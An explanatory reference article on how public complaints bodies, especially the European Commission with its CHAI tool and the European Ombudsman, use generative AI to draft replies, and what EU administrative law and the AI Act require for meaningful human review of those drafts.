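# Generative AI in drafting official replies to complaints, and what human control of the drafts requires

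## Official complaint replies and the software that drafts them

A person or company that thinks a public body has broken the law or taken too long can usually complain in writing and expect a written answer. The complaint handler, the official who examines the complaint and is responsible for the reply, used to write that answer from scratch or from a template. Public bodies have begun to use generative AI, software that composes new text on request, for part of the writing. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, handles thousands of complaints a year and has described a tool, "Complaints Handling with AI", for searching its sources and pre-drafting replies. Such software produces a draft, which is text that no human has yet approved.

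### One complaint, from receipt to dispatch

The stages are easiest to see in an invented case. A physiotherapist who trained in one EU country wants to work in another, where the authority must first recognise her diploma. Within a month of her application, the authority confirms that her file is complete. Seven months after applying, she still has no decision, a clinic is holding a job for her, and she writes to the Commission. She wants it to make the authority decide, and she wants compensation for lost wages. Directive 2005/36/EC, the EU law on professional qualifications, allows the authority three months from a complete file, and one month more for professions like hers. On her account, the authority is well past its deadline.

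The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication from the Commission EU law* (2017) contains the rules for people who report a breach of EU law by a member state. The physiotherapist pays nothing, fills in a standard form in any official EU language, and need not show that the breach affects her personally. Staff then decide whether her complaint is admissible, that is, whether the Commission may examine it. The Commission does not register a letter as a complaint if it is anonymous, names no member state, contains no grievance or clearly falls outside EU law. Nor does it register a complaint about a private firm unless public authorities were involved. The physiotherapist's complaint is admissible because it concerns an authority and relies on an EU directive, but a complaint that the clinic offered her too little money would not be.

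Her complaint now goes into THEMIS/Complaints, the case system that the European Commission introduced in April 2023. Under the 2017 rules, she should receive an acknowledgement within 15 working days of the Commission receiving her complaint. The Commission has told the European Ombudsman, the independent office that investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that since May 2024 the system has sent the acknowledgement automatically if no official has done so within 20 working days of registration. The automatic letter therefore goes out only when the Commission has already missed the 15-day deadline.

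In her case, the handler mostly needs to establish dates. These include when she applied and when the file became complete, since the deadline runs from then. The handler also needs to know whether the authority has since asked her for anything. She can supply some of this herself, and the Commission can ask the member state for the rest, for instance through an informal exchange called EU Pilot, for which it has set a nine-month benchmark. The Commission must not disclose her identity to that state without her agreement, which makes it difficult to ask what happened to her particular file.

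In the legal analysis, the handler has to separate whether the authority broke the directive from whether the Commission will act on it, which is at the Commission's discretion. In a letter to another complainant, the European Commission (2019) explained that it may decline to open formal proceedings even where it considers that a breach has occurred, and that such proceedings cannot end in an order for damages to an individual. The physiotherapist may therefore be right about the delay and still get neither of the things she asked for. The Commission generally aims to decide within a year of registering a complaint whether to open proceedings or close the case.

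Commission staff draft the substantive reply only after that. They already have templates with standard paragraphs to choose from, so a language model would replace wording that stays the same from letter to letter with wording that is new each time and that somebody has to read in full. Who approves the reply depends on its content. The College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, decides whether to open an infringement procedure, the formal action against a member state, but a routine letter does not need a decision by the College. After approval, the office sends the letter and keeps a copy on the file.

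Many complaints never reach this stage. The Commission's justice department received more than a quarter of all complaints in recent years. It has arranged for a contact centre to reply within 15 working days to those that are manifestly unfounded or clearly outside EU law.

### Kinds of reply and the cost of an error

An acknowledgement confirms that the complaint has arrived and gives its registration number. Most mistakes in it do little harm. A wrong number leads to a misfiled letter and some irritation, and a second letter corrects it. However, an acknowledgement sent to the wrong person also discloses that somebody has complained.

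An information letter explains the law or points the complainant to another body. People act on these letters, though an office may be tempted to check them lightly because they bind nobody. If the handler wrongly tells the physiotherapist that the authority has twelve months to decide, she will wait another five months. If the letter leaves her believing that her complaint to Brussels suspends the time limit for an action in a national court, she may lose the chance to bring one. Such errors are material, meaning that they could change what a complainant does, is owed or believes about her rights. Information letters are also common. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 57.5% of the new complaints the office dealt with in 2025 ended in advice or a transfer to another complaints body, and another 28.7% in a reply that no further advice was possible. The office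 opened an inquiry in only 13.8%.

In a refusal to act, the office tells the complainant that it will take the matter no further. The Commission normally warns her first, explaining its grounds for closing the case and giving her four weeks to comment. If she does not answer, it closes the case, even if the grounds are wrong. A complainant without a lawyer who is wrongly told that her file is incomplete may not reply because she assumes that the officials know better. She can still go to the Ombudsman if the Commission failed to follow its own procedure, but by then she has lost months.

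A binding decision changes somebody's legal position, as the national authority's ruling on the physiotherapist's diploma does. An error in that ruling can keep her out of work until the authority corrects it or a court overturns the ruling. The Commission's letters to her are not binding decisions in this sense, because the Commission does not recognise diplomas. A draft that gives her the impression that it does is materially wrong even if every citation is correct.

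Separate rules apply when a company complains that a rival has broken competition law. Kamiński explains in *Rejection of Complaints* that these rules allow a national competition authority to reject the complaint because other cases have priority.

### The terms

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting likely next words. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. Given the physiotherapist's complaint, a model can produce a courteous, well-ordered reply in seconds, including a deadline, but how well the reply reads is no guide to whether the deadline is correct.

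The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software finds relevant documents, in this case perhaps the directive and some earlier replies about late recognition, and writes an answer from them. This makes hallucinations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Hallucinations are statements or references that a language model produces without any basis in fact or in its sources, such as a judgment that no court ever gave. Many errors are not hallucinations. If the software retrieves an outdated version of the directive and copies its deadline accurately, the draft is still wrong, and a reviewer who checks only that the cited document exists will miss the error.

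Offices that use these tools generally promise a human in the loop, meaning that no output takes effect until a person has approved it. The term doesn't specify how carefully that person must check the output. The worry is that they will show automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and overlook evidence against it. For example, a complaint handler might approve a draft that calls a file incomplete while the authority's confirmation that it is complete is open on another screen.

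### Why offices want help now

The European Ombudsman handled 2,264 complaints in 2024 and 3,490 in 2025, an increase of 54%. Its establishment plan has 75 posts. Complaints within its mandate rose from 875 to 1,241 and those outside it from 1,389 to 2,249, so about seven in ten of the additional complaints were outside the mandate. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%. Often the complainant had not first approached the institution concerned, and in many of the new cases the institution named was not responsible for the matter. Staff who would once have sent the complainant back to that institution now have to work out which body, if any, can deal with the complaint.

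The office is more tentative about the cause of the rise than about the counts. In its press release, the European Ombudsman (2026) described the rise as "believed to be in part due to AI tools" that suggest the office to people looking for help. In its annual report, it adds that people also appear to use AI to formulate complaints outside its mandate. It also mentions several mass complaints about the Middle East, European defence and the annulled Romanian presidential election, which arose from politics regardless of what software the senders used. It does not quantify any of these causes.

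Other supervisors report the same pattern. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and linked the increase to automated and AI-based tools (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*). Admissible complaints rose by only 23%, to 133. Ireland's data protection regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, and its chairperson said that many complaints involved AI-generated submissions (Irish Legal News, 2026, *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent*). Privacy authorities across Europe only suspect that AI tools are behind a record year of complaints (Coin-Deleau, 2026, *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*).

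European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints* describes complaints to the Belgian Pensions Ombudsman from future pensioners who asked a chatbot a question, later got a different answer from the pension service, and no longer knew which to trust. This matters for an office considering AI for drafting its own replies, because some complainants will compare the official letter with a chatbot's account of the law, and an error in the letter will confirm their doubts.

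British accounts from November 2026 stress the length of complaints as much as their number. In TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*, councils and other public bodies describe long complaints written with chatbots, sometimes citing sources that do not exist or do not apply, and growing workloads with no extra budget. Newport City Council in Wales describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is still growing (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). These are useful accounts from people who read the letters, but they are not measurements of length or number.

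*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to collect such testimony. It defines agentic flooding as a surge, caused by AI agents, in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that substantially strains the service. It counts ordinary chatbots as agents. The researchers used a language model with web search to list 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, covering the same 13 fields of government in each. The software then gathered and reviewed evidence on each remaining candidate, and a human checked every recommendation to keep or drop one. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the change. Eighty-four cases met these criteria,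 ten of them in regulatory complaints and reporting. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84.

The researchers measured how widely people in a position to notice a surge attribute it to AI. They did not measure how many complaints AI wrote, and they make no claim about prevalence or cause. Only 25 of the cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the plotted series begin to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that anyone who doubts the link must explain why so many separate bodies made the same mistake. This argument has some force, but it would have more if the bodies had reached their views independently. Officials also read the news, and AI is an easy explanation for a rise in complaints.

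Their finding on the form of the surges is more useful to someone planning a drafting process. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, the surge came from legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, which people then mostly sent in by hand. Software that writes replies faster does not reduce the time needed to read such complaints, and a handler who has not read the complaint will find it hard to judge the draft.

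Public bodies have other ways to cope with complaints besides using AI to draft replies. In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering complaints that arrived by email and began replying with a standard message that pointed to its online form, which guides people through what a complaint needs. The share of complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two. Part of that fall must come from no longer counting emailed complaints, but staff no longer have to process them either. Among the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments added friction such as fees or access limits in 14, made small changes to the design of the service in 13, and introduced their own AI tools in 21, nearly always for a single step of the work.

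## Deciding what the software may do

An office that wants to use AI has to decide which tasks to give the software and which complaints to keep away from it. Answering a complaint involves sorting it, searching for law and past cases, summarising the papers, extracting the legal points, drafting, polishing the style and deciding the outcome. Offices usually describe every task except the decision as support for staff. This is fair as long as the official still reads the complaint and the sources. An official who reads only a summary and a draft depends on what the software included, even if she formally makes the decision.

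### The tasks one by one

Sorting puts a complaint into a category, sends it to a team or gives it a place in the queue. It is easy to test, because staff can check a batch of complaints afterwards and count how many went to the right place. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) has published such figures for its *Correspondence Triage* software, which has processed all email to the ministry's correspondence address since March 2024, an average of 30,540 messages a month. One component classifies each email as one that should go to another department, get a standard reply or become a case, and it is right about 60% of the time. An older version was right about 34% of the time, but the FCDO also gives 73% for what appears to be the same version, without explaining the difference. Accuracy measured during development may not hold for the mail that arrives in practice,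 so an office should test sorting on its own recent complaints.

A sorting error matters little if the wrong team receives a letter and passes it on, but it is serious if nobody reads the letter. The FCDO's software also marks emails that need no reply, and in tests it was right nine times out of ten. Staff review the emails after sorting, and without that review, a person whose email the software had wrongly marked would never hear back. The supplier, Microsoft, also applies a content filter. When the filter treats an email as offensive or too sensitive, the model returns nothing useful, and the FCDO leaves the email for a person to look at. A very urgent complaint, such as one about abuse in a care home, could well trigger such a filter.

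Newer search tools use semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than by matching words. If the physiotherapist writes that the authority is "sitting on her papers", the search can still find the provision on time limits. The handler then reads the provision in its original wording. She can quickly discard an irrelevant result, but she cannot see a relevant judgment that the search missed. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, the energy and water ombudsman in South Australia (EWOSA) uses AI to find and summarise its approved policies, and staff check the relevant sources before relying on an answer.

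GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, an opinion piece, gives the best argument against summaries, which are tempting when complaints run to hundreds of pages. Once somebody accepts a summary into the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of the source. A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement, by turning uncertainty into confident administrative language. Suppose a complainant writes that, as far as she remembers, an official told her on the phone that her file was complete. If the summary lists the file as complete, it treats as settled a point that the handler was supposed to establish.

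Extracting legal points means answering a question such as how long the authority has to decide. The answer may be a single sentence, which a handler can check quickly if the source is next to it. But short answers tend to leave out exceptions. An answer of "three months" would omit the extra month for physiotherapists, and a physiotherapist who complained after three and a half months would be wrongly told that the authority is late. South Korea has opened a tool for this kind of question to all its central and local officials. Three ministries built the "AI legal assistant" in about a month and began a trial on 14 July 2026, as the law firm Shin & Kim reports in *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026). The tool's answers serve as material for an interim review and are not a final legal judgment.

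Drafting promises to save the most time, but it also brings together the mistakes from every earlier task in the text that the complainant will read. The Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* found broad public acceptance in Britain of AI for both purposes, provided that the department focused on quality. Some participants nevertheless remained highly sceptical about AI drafting letters because they felt that letters required more empathy, a concern that better fact-checking won't resolve.

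Polishing can change the legal meaning of an official letter even when the handler has supplied the content, because small words can matter legally. An edit for plain language can turn "the Commission may decline to open proceedings" into "the Commission will not open proceedings". The new wording is shorter and clearer, but it states a refusal instead of a possibility. The handler knows what she meant, so if the software marks its changes, she can check them in a minute or two.

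Few offices let software answer or act without an official's approval. Gwangju, a city in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province, allows it for simple matters. In December 2025 the city began a trial of a chatbot and a telephone bot, which operates from 18:00 to 08:30. For frequent complaints such as illegal parking and dead animals, the software handles everything from taking the report to forwarding it to the responsible department, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju City Becomes First in Korea to Launch Generative AI Administrative Services*. Such complaints mostly need a parking warden or a cleaning crew, and errors are easy to correct.

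*Introducing the new virtual assistant*, from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, describes an assistant that is harder to judge. This English complaints body tested the software before launch and uses it to give people information about how to complain and what the office can and cannot look at, without an official approving each answer. The assistant does not decide any complaint, but someone who is wrongly told that the office cannot help may never submit one, and then no case file will exist in which anyone could find the mistake.

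### The Commission's plans for CHAI

In July 2024, the European Commission described the Complaints Handling with AI (CHAI) tool in reply to questions from the European Ombudsman. Its "smart search" would run semantic searches over legal sources and past cases, and a language model would extract information for the legal analysis from the documents found. "Smart drafting" would use generative AI to pre-draft replies. The Commission did not plan to use CHAI to sort complaints, and it ruled out automated decisions and any direct contact between the tool and complainants.

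CHAI belongs to DG GROW, the Commission department responsible for the single market. In September 2024, Commission officials told the European Ombudsman that a limited group of DG GROW's case handlers was testing it on anonymised information from completed cases. This is a sensible way to begin, because a bad draft cannot harm anybody and the testers can compare each draft with the reply the Commission sent.

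Such a test can also make the software look better than it is. CHAI's sources include past replies to complaints, and if the reply to a test case was among them, the tool could have copied it, which would be impossible with a new complaint. The Commission has not said whether it removed those replies before testing. If the testers used tidy extracts, the test also left out a difficult part of the job, finding the grievance in a long and disorderly letter.

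The Commission promised that CHAI would always link generated text to the original texts, so that staff could check one against the other. It also promised training on what the tool can and cannot do. Staff would remain fully responsible for the legal accuracy of a reply, and their superiors would have to approve each reply through the same steps as any other draft.

The Ombudsman had asked how the Commission would prevent automation bias and avoid multiplying past mistakes. The Commission answered that smart drafting would offer separate ideas for each issue in a complaint, and that staff would have to choose from several solutions and assemble the final reply themselves. In the physiotherapist's case, the handler would look at one set of suggestions on the deadline and another on compensation. This makes it harder to send a letter that nobody has read. It does less to stop past mistakes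 from multiplying, because several suggestions may derive from the same mistaken reply, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

Some of the other assurances are weaker. The Commission argued that CHAI respects the principle of lawfulness because it uses the same data as staff, but lawful data can still be out of date or irrelevant to the case. It also argued that CHAI supports equal treatment because the data contain no personal information from the complainant. But in a dispute over a foreign diploma, the country where the complainant trained is part of the legal question, so it remains in the data even after her name is removed.

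The Commission's most important admission, made in reply to the Ombudsman, was that it had no standard process for officials to verify the output of these tools. Each system owner had to define its own process and monitor its own tool in use. The Commission was still working on guidelines. DG GROW would therefore both design the check on CHAI and have to notice if it failed. Approval by a superior only partly fills this gap, because it suits letters whose author has read the sources, and a superior can't easily tell from a well-written draft whether the author has done so.

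The choice of functions may also depend on the law on AI. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems. These fall into listed categories, which include some uses in public benefits, migration and the courts. At the September 2024 meeting, the Commission could not yet say whether CHAI was high-risk. Its officials explained that a system owner could give up some functions to keep a system from becoming high-risk. This may make the tool simpler and safer, but the tool may equally keep every function that does not make it high-risk, including functions whose errors can deprive a complainant of her remedy. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative*, from December 2024, takes the view that the principles of good administration apply to such tools whether or not they are high-risk.

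CHAI was still in development at that point. The Commission had said it would decide on the tool's future after the tests, and would publish a data protection record and a privacy statement before launching the pilot. Since then it does not appear to have published any test results, decision to continue or abandon CHAI, or account of its use on live complaints. Outsiders therefore have the Commission's 2024 description of the tool but no figures on how well it drafts.

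### Where other complaint bodies draw the line

The European Ombudsman is using GPT@EC, a general-purpose chat system that the Commission makes available to EU institutions, in a pilot project. Its *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) lists what staff may do with the system. They may use it to edit drafts of letters, recommendations and decisions for clearer language and more logical structure, to summarise and analyse large documents, and to research basic information, such as the applicable law or the complaint mechanisms in a member state. The office warns that the well-known inaccuracies of language models may limit their use for research. Staff alone take decisions, make recommendations, assess admissibility, determine outcomes and set priorities among complaints.

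The warning about research should be taken seriously because the office's most common kind of reply refers the complainant elsewhere. If GPT@EC names the wrong national body and nobody notices, the mistake goes into that reply.

Summarising a complaint is also difficult to separate from assessing its admissibility. The Ombudsman usually expects people to approach the institution concerned before they complain, and the only evidence that somebody did so may be a single email in a long attachment. If GPT@EC omits that email from its summary, a member of staff who relies on the summary will find the complaint inadmissible. She will have made the assessment herself, as the rules require, but from incomplete information. A rule that reserves admissibility for staff should therefore also require them to check the original documents on the points that decide it.

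The Ombudsman also faces an institutional difficulty, because it investigates the Commission and now works with software that the Commission hosts. The European Ombudsman notice on AI, dated December 2025, says that the agreement between them keeps Commission staff from seeing drafts and case material without authorisation. Other supervisory bodies that rent tools from an institution they supervise will need a similar agreement. The Ombudsman's office also set up a cross-department taskforce and recruited an AI officer, according to its annual report.

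The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, lets AI help set priorities but not write letters. This is almost the reverse of the practice in Strasbourg, where a language model may improve a letter's wording but has no part in setting priorities. Under the Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement*, last updated in April 2026, AI writes a short summary of each complaint. Staff use it to find the right team and pick out the most urgent cases, but never to decide what action to take. AI also fills in complaint forms from letters and emails, and an officer must confirm each entry. The office does not allow AI-generated text in external communications, so officers write every letter to a complainant themselves.

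The Australian ban on outgoing text prevents the software from sending a hallucinated deadline directly to a complainant. It doesn't protect someone whose case is urgent because of an eviction date that the summary left out. The European rule does, provided that staff read the complaint before they rank it, but an edited sentence may still mean more than the handler intended. An office with a long queue should worry more about the summaries, because a misjudged priority there can delay a case by months.

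According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, the NDIS Commission, which regulates disability services in Australia, planned to use language models in early 2026, but only to annotate complaints, incident reports and similar documents with summary information.

The New South Wales Ombudsman's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set stricter limits on tools publicly available online, such as ChatGPT. Officers may not use them to decide whether the office has jurisdiction, assess a complaint, choose what action to take, form a legal opinion or write to a particular complainant about her case. They may be allowed to use AI to draft a general template for such letters. An official can then check the template carefully once, without time pressure, and no complainant's details enter the prompt.

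The policy gives two main reasons for these limits. One is that confidential information could leak through the prompts, which an internal tool would largely prevent. The other is that a complainant may feel a lack of respect or compassion if a non-human decides or communicates on a matter that affects her personally, and an internal tool would not change that. When the policy appeared in August 2023, the office had no internal tools and left the conditions for them to a later risk assessment. An office that copies the NSW rules should therefore ask which of its own reasons for them would still apply if it moved to more secure software.

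One office in Brazil's federal ombudsman system uses AI for a task that the European Ombudsman reserves for people. According to the office's account on Apolitical, a website where public servants share their projects, the software identifies the type of each incoming submission, assesses whether the institution has jurisdiction, detects sensitive information and possible irregularities, suggests how to proceed and writes a standard summary. A public servant reviews everything and takes the final decision. The project costs about 30 dollars a month. The office reports less effort and more consistency but has not yet measured either systematically. Consistency is not always a benefit, because software that misunderstands a rule on jurisdiction will misapply it to every submission.

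South Korea has moved furthest towards combining the tasks. Citizens send complaints to all kinds of public bodies through one national website, e-People, run by the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC). The International Ombudsman Institute's *ACRC Introduces Generative AI to the e-People System* describes one service that helps officials draft answers and another that translates complaints. 김 (2026) reports in *연 1만7000건 농식품 민원, AI가 읽고 답변 초안까지 만든다* that the agriculture ministry has software that reads about 17,000 complaints a year as they arrive, finds the responsible department and drafts a reply.

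Since 5 February 2026, Korean authorities have also been testing a service for frequent and duplicate complaints. Guava News' *Siheung City Pilot Tests Generative AI for Frequent, Duplicate Civil Complaints* (2026), a summary of a local newspaper report, lists the city of Siheung, the land ministry and the metropolitan city of Incheon among the participants. The software groups similar or identical complaints so that officials can manage them as one. This makes good sense when 300 people send the same text about a planned road, and an official then has time to spend an hour on the common reply. Grouping is risky when complaints only look alike. If ten people complain about late recognition of their diplomas and one of them never sent in her certificate, a reply that suits the other nine will mislead her.

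### Two British drafting tools

British government departments follow a common standard when they publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. According to DSIT's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the records are compulsory for some organisations and tools and recommended for the wider public sector. Two of the records describe tools that draft letters, and they show that "drafting" can mean a wide range of tasks.

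When a member of staff pastes in an email from the public, the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* searches the department's briefing packs and writes a complete email in reply. If the packs do not cover the topic, it returns a fixed sentence to that effect. The official can edit or rewrite the text before copying it into a new message, and is supposed to check it again at that point. When the department published the record in December 2025, the tool had not yet entered user testing and drew on four briefing documents, with about 400 planned. The department expects the finished tool to deal with 80% of roughly 1,000 queries a month.

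It also expects the average drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one. But a person who spends half an hour finding and reading a briefing pack has done much of the checking by the time she has written the reply. Nobody can check an answer against a document of 20 to 200 pages in one minute, so the new figure either excludes review or allows for very little of it. An office that plans its staffing on that figure in effect limits how carefully its staff can check the drafts.

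The department rates the risk as low. It responds to the risk that staff rely too much on the tool by pointing out that the briefing packs contain only public information. This addresses concerns about confidentiality well, but it does not help a parent who is told the wrong rule on school admissions.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, leaves much less to the model in its *Correspondence Drafting Tool*. The software fills standard templates with details from the case management system. A language model picks the template where fixed rules can't, and rewrites complex legal language in plain words. An author, a reviewer and an approver then work on the letter. In August 2025 the tool had 30 users and had handled 230 requests. The model had produced about 19,850 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 86 per request. That is perhaps 65 words,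 which suggests that most of each letter still came from the template.

The prosecutors' design has a clear advantage for a complaints office, because reviewers know the template and can concentrate on the few new sentences. Its disadvantage is that templates work badly for unusual letters. The education department's tool is more flexible, but the department uses it for policy enquiries, where the same answer is usually right for everyone. The right reply to a complaint often depends on what happened to one person, which a briefing pack doesn't cover.

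### Complaints to keep away from the software

Some complaints are unsuitable for the software whatever the task. The European Ombudsman tells its staff not to enter data on criminal convictions or special categories of personal data, such as health, into GPT@EC. Staff fill in a form when they come across documents that contain such data. This rule protects privacy and also keeps the software from being used on many of the complaints in which a careless reply would do the most harm.

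Besides privacy, the risk of missing a serious concern is a ground for exclusion. The lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer warn that AI tools may miss nuance or fail to identify safeguarding and equality issues. About 40 schools in England already use an AI-assisted platform to log and categorise complaints, with AI helping to draft the responses. A parent may write three pages about homework and mention in one line that her child is afraid of a teacher. Categorising that complaint as being about homework would fit most of the text but leave out the child's fear. If an office cannot be sure that its sorting will catch such a line, a person should read every complaint before any tool categorises it.

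An office should also exclude complaints that raise a new legal question, because a tool that draws on past replies will offer the nearest old answer. It should likewise exclude complaints about its own staff and complaints about an earlier AI-assisted reply, which the software may well find among its sources and repeat.

### Matching the task to the reply

For the remaining complaints, the right limit depends on how much an error in the reply could harm the complainant, so in the table below the software does less of the writing as the possible harm grows. For refusals, the handler writes down her reasons before she sees any generated text, so that she has something of her own to compare it with. This gives up much of the time the software could save on refusals. An office that considers this too great a loss can save time more safely on advice and transfers, which are more numerous and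 easier to standardise.

**Reply types, permitted tasks and checks (this reference's own synthesis, not the rules of any body named above)**

| Type of reply | What the software may do | Check before the reply goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Fill a fixed template from the case system; no language model needed | The system matches name, address and case number; staff look at a sample |
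| Advice to contact another body, or a transfer | Sort, search, suggest the body, draft from approved paragraphs | The handler reads the complaint and confirms on an official source that the body is competent |
| Information letter about the law | Search, extract legal points with links to the sources, draft | The handler opens the source for every deadline, right and remedy, and checks that the rule fits this complainant |
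| Common reply to near-identical complaints | Group the complaints, draft one reply | The handler checks the common reply as an information letter, and staff read each complaint for facts that set it apart |
| Refusal to act, including the warning that precedes it | Search, propose a chronology, polish text that the handler has written | The handler writes the reasons first; a second official compares them with the original documents |
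| Binding decision | Search; suggest changes of style, each one marked | The responsible official decides and writes the reasons from the full file, then accepts or rejects each change |

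## What makes human control of a draft meaningful

An official can approve a draft after reading it twice with the sources open or after looking at it for ten seconds, and the signature on the letter will be the same. The law distinguishes between these approvals, but the rules are scattered. Long-standing duties of good administration govern how an official must reach a conclusion. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the people who oversee certain systems, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions.

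### Duties that apply with or without software

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have the EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. An institution must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm them, and it must give reasons for its decisions. The article binds the EU's own bodies, but national authorities have similar duties under their own law and, when they apply EU law, under the general principles of EU law.

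In the closing note to her inquiry into the Commission's use of AI, the European Ombudsman compared these duties with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and found that they largely correspond. She relied on *Masdar v Commission* (2008), a case about an unpaid subcontractor on EU aid projects, for the duty of care. The subcontractor lost, but the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU administration must act with care and caution towards the public. She relied on *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) for the quality of evidence. In that merger case, the Court required evidence to be accurate, reliable and consistent, and to include everything relevant to a complex situation.

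Completeness is the hardest of these to check in a draft. Suppose the draft reply to the physiotherapist states that the authority asked her for another document in March, so her file was incomplete. The sentence has a source link, which points to the passage said to support it, and the link leads to the authority's letter. But the file also contains her answer, sent two days later with the document attached. The software did not use that answer, so no link leads to it, and the handler will find it only by going through the file. The Ombudsman's extension of the *Tetra Laval* standard to everyday administration is reasonable, even though the case concerned a court's review of a banned merger and no court would examine an ordinary letter so closely. An incomplete file misleads a complainant as easily as it misleads a company.

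Under the duty to give reasons, the EU courts expect a statement of reasons to show the reasoning that the institution followed. A language model can write equally respectable justifications for closing a case and for pursuing it. If the handler chooses the first because it reads well, the letter gives reasons that nobody at the Commission followed. The complainant would then be arguing against a justification that played no part in the outcome.

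Commission officials told the European Ombudsman in September 2024 that replies to infringement complaints are "not binding decisions". This is correct, but it is a weak argument for a lighter check. The Charter's duty to give reasons applies to decisions, and since *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) an individual cannot ask the EU courts to overturn the Commission's refusal to open proceedings against a member state. If no judge will examine the refusal, the handler and her superior are the last people likely to notice an error before the physiotherapist relies on the reply. The Commission's own complaint rules also commit it to explaining its grounds before it closes a case.

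### When complaint drafting is high-risk

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider, usually the developer, intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), requiring a person to approve the system's output does not, on its own, change that classification. Having an official sign every reply therefore does not settle whether the drafting system is high-risk.

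Annex III covers some complaints because of their subject, though it has no entry for complaint handling in general. One entry covers evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. Another covers examining asylum, visa and residence applications and associated complaints. A third covers helping courts to research and apply the law, and similar use in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A tool that drafts replies to people contesting a refusal of sickness benefit may therefore be high-risk, while one that answers complaints about missed bin collections is not. An ombudsman scheme that makes binding awards against banks should check the entry on dispute resolution carefully.

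CHAI probably falls outside the list as the Commission has described it, because its handlers examine whether a member state has broken EU law. They don't award benefits or grant residence permits, even when a complaint is about one.

A system on the list can fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if the provider shows that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has completed, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or performs a preparatory task. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their health or reliability.

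Disputes over drafting tools will usually be about whether the tool performs a preparatory task. The European Commission distinguishes general information from an evaluation of the case. A tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines could qualify as preparatory, because it does not analyse the individual case, but a tool that produces a specific recommendation does not qualify. The Commission's collection of examples, *Essential Services*, applies this distinction to chatbots. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits is high-risk, even though the official decides and remains responsible. A chatbot is exempt if it only supplies existing facts, such as the applicant's age.

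On this reading, the exception covers semantic search over the law but not a draft that concludes "the refusal was lawful because you exceeded the income limit". Polishing a finished letter can count as improving completed human work, as long as the change does not affect anyone's rights or legal position. An office also can't divide a drafting tool into search, summary and writing modules and claim the exception for each. If their joint output materially influences an individual decision, the European Commission treats them as one system.

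The examples are less consistent on summaries. The guidelines exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Human involvement was not supposed to affect whether a system is on the list, but here it helps determine whether a listed system is exempt. The guidelines allow for this because the official's role can show that a task is preparatory. But if officials in practice read only the summary, the exemption is no longer justified, even though the provider's paperwork is still in order.

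The provider makes this assessment itself. It has to document its reasoning before the system goes into service and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can challenge the classification, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU institutions' own systems. An inspector should check more than the document, for instance whether officials open the reports they are supposed to review.

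These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published in May 2026 and opened for comment until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The examples may change, but an office that buys a tool now would be unwise to rely on a more lenient reading.

### What the Act requires of overseers, and from when

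Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine. This is a modest requirement, because a busy handler can know about this tendency and still approve a draft with the wrong deadline.

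Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An office that builds its own tool, as the Commission is doing with CHAI, would have to meet both articles if the tool were high-risk.

The list in Article 26(2) does not include time. "Support" could cover it, and a sensible court might well read it that way. But going by the wording alone, an office could give a trained and fully authorised handler four minutes per letter and claim to comply.

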